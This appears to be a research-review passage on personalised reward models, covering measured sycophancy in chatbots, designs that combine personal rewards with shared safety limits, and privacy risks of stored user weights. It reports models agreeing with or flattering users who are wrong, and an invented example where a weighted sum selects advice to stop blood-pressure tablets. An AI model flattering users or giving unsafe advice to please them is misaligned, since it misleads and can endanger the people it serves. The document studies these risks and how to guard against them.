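The evidence on personalisation and sycophancy comes mostly from studies that put information or instructions in the prompt, so it bears only indirectly on personal reward models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US college students, who sent 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic only if it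 did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
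| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Knowledge of the user cannot explain all of the rise in sycophancy. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than the information in the profile. Unrelated conversations with no details about the user also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. Because the user was in the wrong in every scenario, the study can't show whether the models had become less discerning or just more agreeable in general.

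In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) address that problem by labelling whether each claim deserves agreement. They looked for pressure towards agreement in three places, starting with people's recorded choices. In Anthropic's HH data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of this agreement was warranted, but when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Arena figure is more worrying for personal rewards because Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, as users of a personalised system would.

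The second source was the rubrics that model judges use to score answers. A rubric for "social harmony", written by a language model, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised 20 such values, and it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics suppressed those values. This shows a risk for P-GenRM, which writes a rubric for each user. The gap doesn't estimate how large the effect would be by accident, because the researchers picked values that were likely to cause trouble.

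The third source was the user profile. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to lead a model to agree with a particular synthetic persona. Placing that persona's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so here the match between profile and message mattered.

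Memory tools show a similar pattern. In *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' false statements was 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made useful personalisation worse.

None of this shows that people make worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people economic and social choices from a set of 30 tasks. Participants stated their initial leaning, either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. It also brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together,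 although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart.

A prompt that made the chatbot more supportive raised the figure from 62% to 77% and removed almost all of the convergence, and participants found this version slightly less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to flattery discount it, which is plausible, since frequent AI users converged more. Few of the tasks touched on a person's identity, where flattery may work better. The experiment also raised sycophancy only by changing the chatbot's instructions, whereas a reward fitted to one person's choices might select for the kind of flattery that person does not notice.

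### Three ways to combine a personal reward with a shared limit

Let c(x, y) be a shared cost between 0 and 1, which a checking model assigns to answer y for being unsafe or inaccurate. The simplest design subtracts it from the personal reward:

score(y) = r_u(x, y) − γ · c(x, y)

This is a weighted sum in which γ determines how heavily violations are penalised. The second design discards every answer with c(x, y) above a threshold t and returns the remaining answer with the highest r_u(x, y).

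The third design has no check at all, and limits how far decoding may move from the base model. It chooses new probabilities π(y) to maximise

average of r_u(x, y) − β · KL, where KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / p(y))

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two probability distributions differ. The solution is π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r_u(x, y) / β), so a larger β keeps the text closer to what the base model would have written.

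Suppose a user who likes reassurance feels fine and asks whether to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. The base model can give three answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | r_u | c | Sum, γ = 3 | Passes t = 0.2 | p | π, β = 1 | π, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You know your body, so stop" | 6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | no | 2% | 39% | 6% |
| Warm advice to continue and ask a doctor | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | yes | 58% | 56% | 69% |
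| Blunt advice to continue | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | yes | 40% | 5% | 24% |

The weighted sum returns the dangerous answer because a personal reward of 6 outweighs a penalty of 2.7. Using the threshold instead returns the warm advice, which doesn't give the user's preferred verdict but still has a tone based on their preferences.

Raising γ above 3.75 would correct the sum in this case. But if another user's reward model produced scores twice as large for the same answers, γ would have to exceed 7.5. A single value of γ therefore can't protect all users equally.

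*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* sets the penalty weight γ from data. The operator chooses a limit on the average cost, and the method, LARA, samples answers to a small set of prompts and searches for the γ that meets the limit. The search is easy because, under the ideal steered probabilities, raising γ never raises the average cost. Best-of-N performed best of the decoding methods tested with LARA and came close to retraining.

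However, the budget limits only the average cost, so a hundred answers averaging 0.05 could include five with a cost of 1. The theory also covers only complete answers, so γ is an informed guess for token-by-token steering. LARA was designed around one shared reward. With personal rewards, an operator who calibrated γ on a mixture of users could meet the budget overall while a few people with unusual rewards received most of the unsafe answers. Calibrating γ separately for each user would avoid this but would require sampling answers for everyone.

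With a threshold, a high personal reward can't make up for an answer that fails, so users' rewards don't need a common scale. But a threshold ignores differences in cost among the answers that pass, so an answer with a cost of 0.19 and a reward of 3.1 beats one with a cost of 0.01 and a reward of 3.0. The system also needs a fallback for when no answer passes, such as declining to answer.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this kind of rule to shared rewards, maximising one goal while keeping others above set levels. When the method maximised helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, GPT-4 rated its answers as good or better 22.3% more often than those of the best competing method. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) also rejects the averaged budget and aims to satisfy the safety constraint with probability one.

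The distance limit gives only partial protection. Compared with the base model, the dangerous answer becomes almost twenty times as likely with β = 1 and about three times as likely with β = 3. A deeper problem is that KL measures the size of a change, not its harm. Raising a dangerous answer from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to the distance, while raising a formal greeting from 50% to 90% adds 0.37. A limit tight enough to prevent the first change would also prevent the second, which is the kind of change personalisation is meant to make. Distance limits are better at keeping text coherent than at keeping it safe, and they work best alongside a check on content.

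### When the shared check is wrong

The threshold is reliable only to the extent that c is accurate. If the checking model had given the advice to stop the tablets a cost of 0.15, that answer would have passed and won easily. Answers that pass are ranked by personal reward alone, so the method tends to select the checker's mistakes when the user likes them. If 1% of the base model's answers are dangerous, attractive to the user and missed by the checker, a pool of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one.

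*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the same point formally. With accurate reward and cost models, generating more answers brings the selected one closer to the best safe answer, but errors in either model can prevent this. The paper proposes a softer selection rule to limit the effect of these errors, and reports over 90% safe responses when choosing from ten candidates, compared with 60% for an earlier method. Its base model had also gone through safety training, so selection alone does not explain the result.

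A checker probably makes more errors on accuracy than on safety, because it can often detect abuse from the text alone but needs the relevant facts to detect a false statement. Operators should keep the checker separate from the personal reward model, since Dong and colleagues found that fitting a reward model to preferences can make it worse at assessing safety.

### Two implemented systems in neighbouring settings

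Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, train agents (models that plan and use tools) by scoring each attempt at a task for general quality and for the user's preferences, then adding the two scores with fixed weights. Before adding the preference score, they compare it with a baseline that draws on the user's past rewards and divide the difference by the typical spread of that user's rewards. This deals with the problem of scale that made γ = 3 fail for some users.

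With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 0.771 on a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. The score fell to 0.720 without the shared reward, to 0.721 without the personal reward, and to 0.725 when only the adjustment for each user's history was removed. Without that adjustment, the personal reward was on the wrong scale and hardly better than none. Unlike aligned decoding, this system changes the model's weights through training, and its shared reward measures the quality of the work rather than safety. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a weighted sum prevents unsafe behaviour.

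Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, implement a firm limit. Their router sends each request to one of several models, trying to spend as little as possible while satisfying the user on, say, at least 80% of requests with 95% probability. It picks the model with the lowest value of

price − q · (optimistic estimate of the chance of satisfying the user)

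The number q rises after each disappointing answer and falls after each good one, so a run of failures pushes the router towards better, more expensive models. The router also aims slightly above 80%, because an average of exactly 80% over 1,000 requests would miss the target about half the time. By the paper's approximation, the average has to be about 82%. In simulations, the full method met the target in almost every trial, but it almost never did without q or the safety margin.

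This router chooses between models without steering them. Its limit is based on the user's own satisfaction rather than a shared standard, and the satisfaction ratings were simulated even in the test with real models. An operator could replace "satisfied" with "passed the shared check" without changing the mathematics. But the method needs a fallback model known to exceed the target, and it allows a fixed share of failures, such as one in five, which may be acceptable for tone but not for medical advice.

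### Who sets the limits, and for whom

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) proposes accommodating personal preferences within "universal ethical boundaries", a phrase that leaves open who decides what is universal. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) treats that decision as unavoidably contentious and splits it into which aspects of a model's behaviour users may change and how far. A rude or sarcastic assistant may be fine, while a racist or extremist one could harm others. The paper would let models express different political views within "the limits of liberal democratic values", a boundary that is itself a political position, though a widely shared one.

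Any shared limit reintroduces the averaging that personal rewards were meant to avoid. Suppose a checker wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable answers overall. The rate could be 1% for 95% of users and 21% for the other 5%. The wrongly blocked answers are likely to include dialect, identity terms, replies to hate speech and reclaimed slurs, which strict filters can suppress according to *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), a study of personal settings for toxic language. A strong minority preference can sometimes outweigh a mistaken penalty in a weighted sum, but it can never override a threshold, for the same reason that the threshold stopped the advice about the tablets.

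The first argument for wide user control is that users understand their purpose better than any checker does, as with a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue. If only the user bears the consequences, overriding an informed choice needs a strong justification, and an operator's caution may reflect its legal exposure more than the user's interests. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that adults can benefit from advice they know is slanted.

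One reason for firm shared limits is to protect people outside the conversation, who can't consent to abuse or discrimination. A limit that weakens when a user's preference is strong protects them least from the users most determined to harm them. Such users could train their own reward model to favour hostility by repeatedly choosing hostile answers. *Beyond a Global Norm* warns that permissive settings may weaken safeguards in this way. Firm limits can also protect the user, since repeatedly picking flattering answers isn't the same as deliberately asking for falsehoods.

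Personal rewards and shared limits conflict less when the limits cover what an answer asserts and the rewards cover how it is delivered, as in the example of the tablets. Using stated preferences can also ease the conflict, because a request a user makes knowingly carries more authority than a pattern in their choices, and the user can inspect and correct it, as with Drift's readable attribute weights. Neither approach resolves the hardest cases, such as contested political claims or a patient who has understood the risk and wants support for refusing treatment.

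### What a stored reward model reveals about its user

Anyone with access to a personal reward model can use it to predict what the user likes. An intruder could write two answers that differ only in their political slant and compare the rewards. If one scores 1.5 higher, the probability that the user prefers it is 82% under the Bradley-Terry model. This can work even if the user has never discussed politics, provided that the shared components track political language and the user's other choices happened to affect the weights on those components. If the weights are based on only a few noisy choices, the guess could easily be wrong, but an employer or insurer might still act on it.

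User weights can also work as a fingerprint. Six weights, each rounded to one of ten levels, allow up to a million combinations. That may be enough to link one person's accounts on two services that use the same components.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, makes these risks credible, although it does not test personal reward models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) surveys attacks that detect whether a particular person or interaction was in the training data. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) shows that exposed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent items, can reveal which items they stand for, and that this can lead to users being re-identified. Obscuring the numbers reduces the leak but makes the recommendations less useful.

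Deleting a user's conversations but keeping the weights does not remove what the system has inferred about them. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) separates four channels of leakage: access to data, inference, the system's behaviour, and combinations of its parts. It warns against treating a guarantee about one component as a guarantee about the whole system. Even when the weights are well protected, they affect the text the assistant produces, so a colleague who borrows the account may learn something about the user from how the assistant writes.

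Storing the weights on the user's own device would reduce the first risk, and the threshold design suits this. The provider would generate several answers, discard those that fail the shared check and send the rest. The device would then pick one with the personal reward model. The provider would never need the weights, and the user could not use them to bypass the limit. This arrangement would require a reward model small enough for the device, and the provider would have to pay to generate answers that the user never sees.
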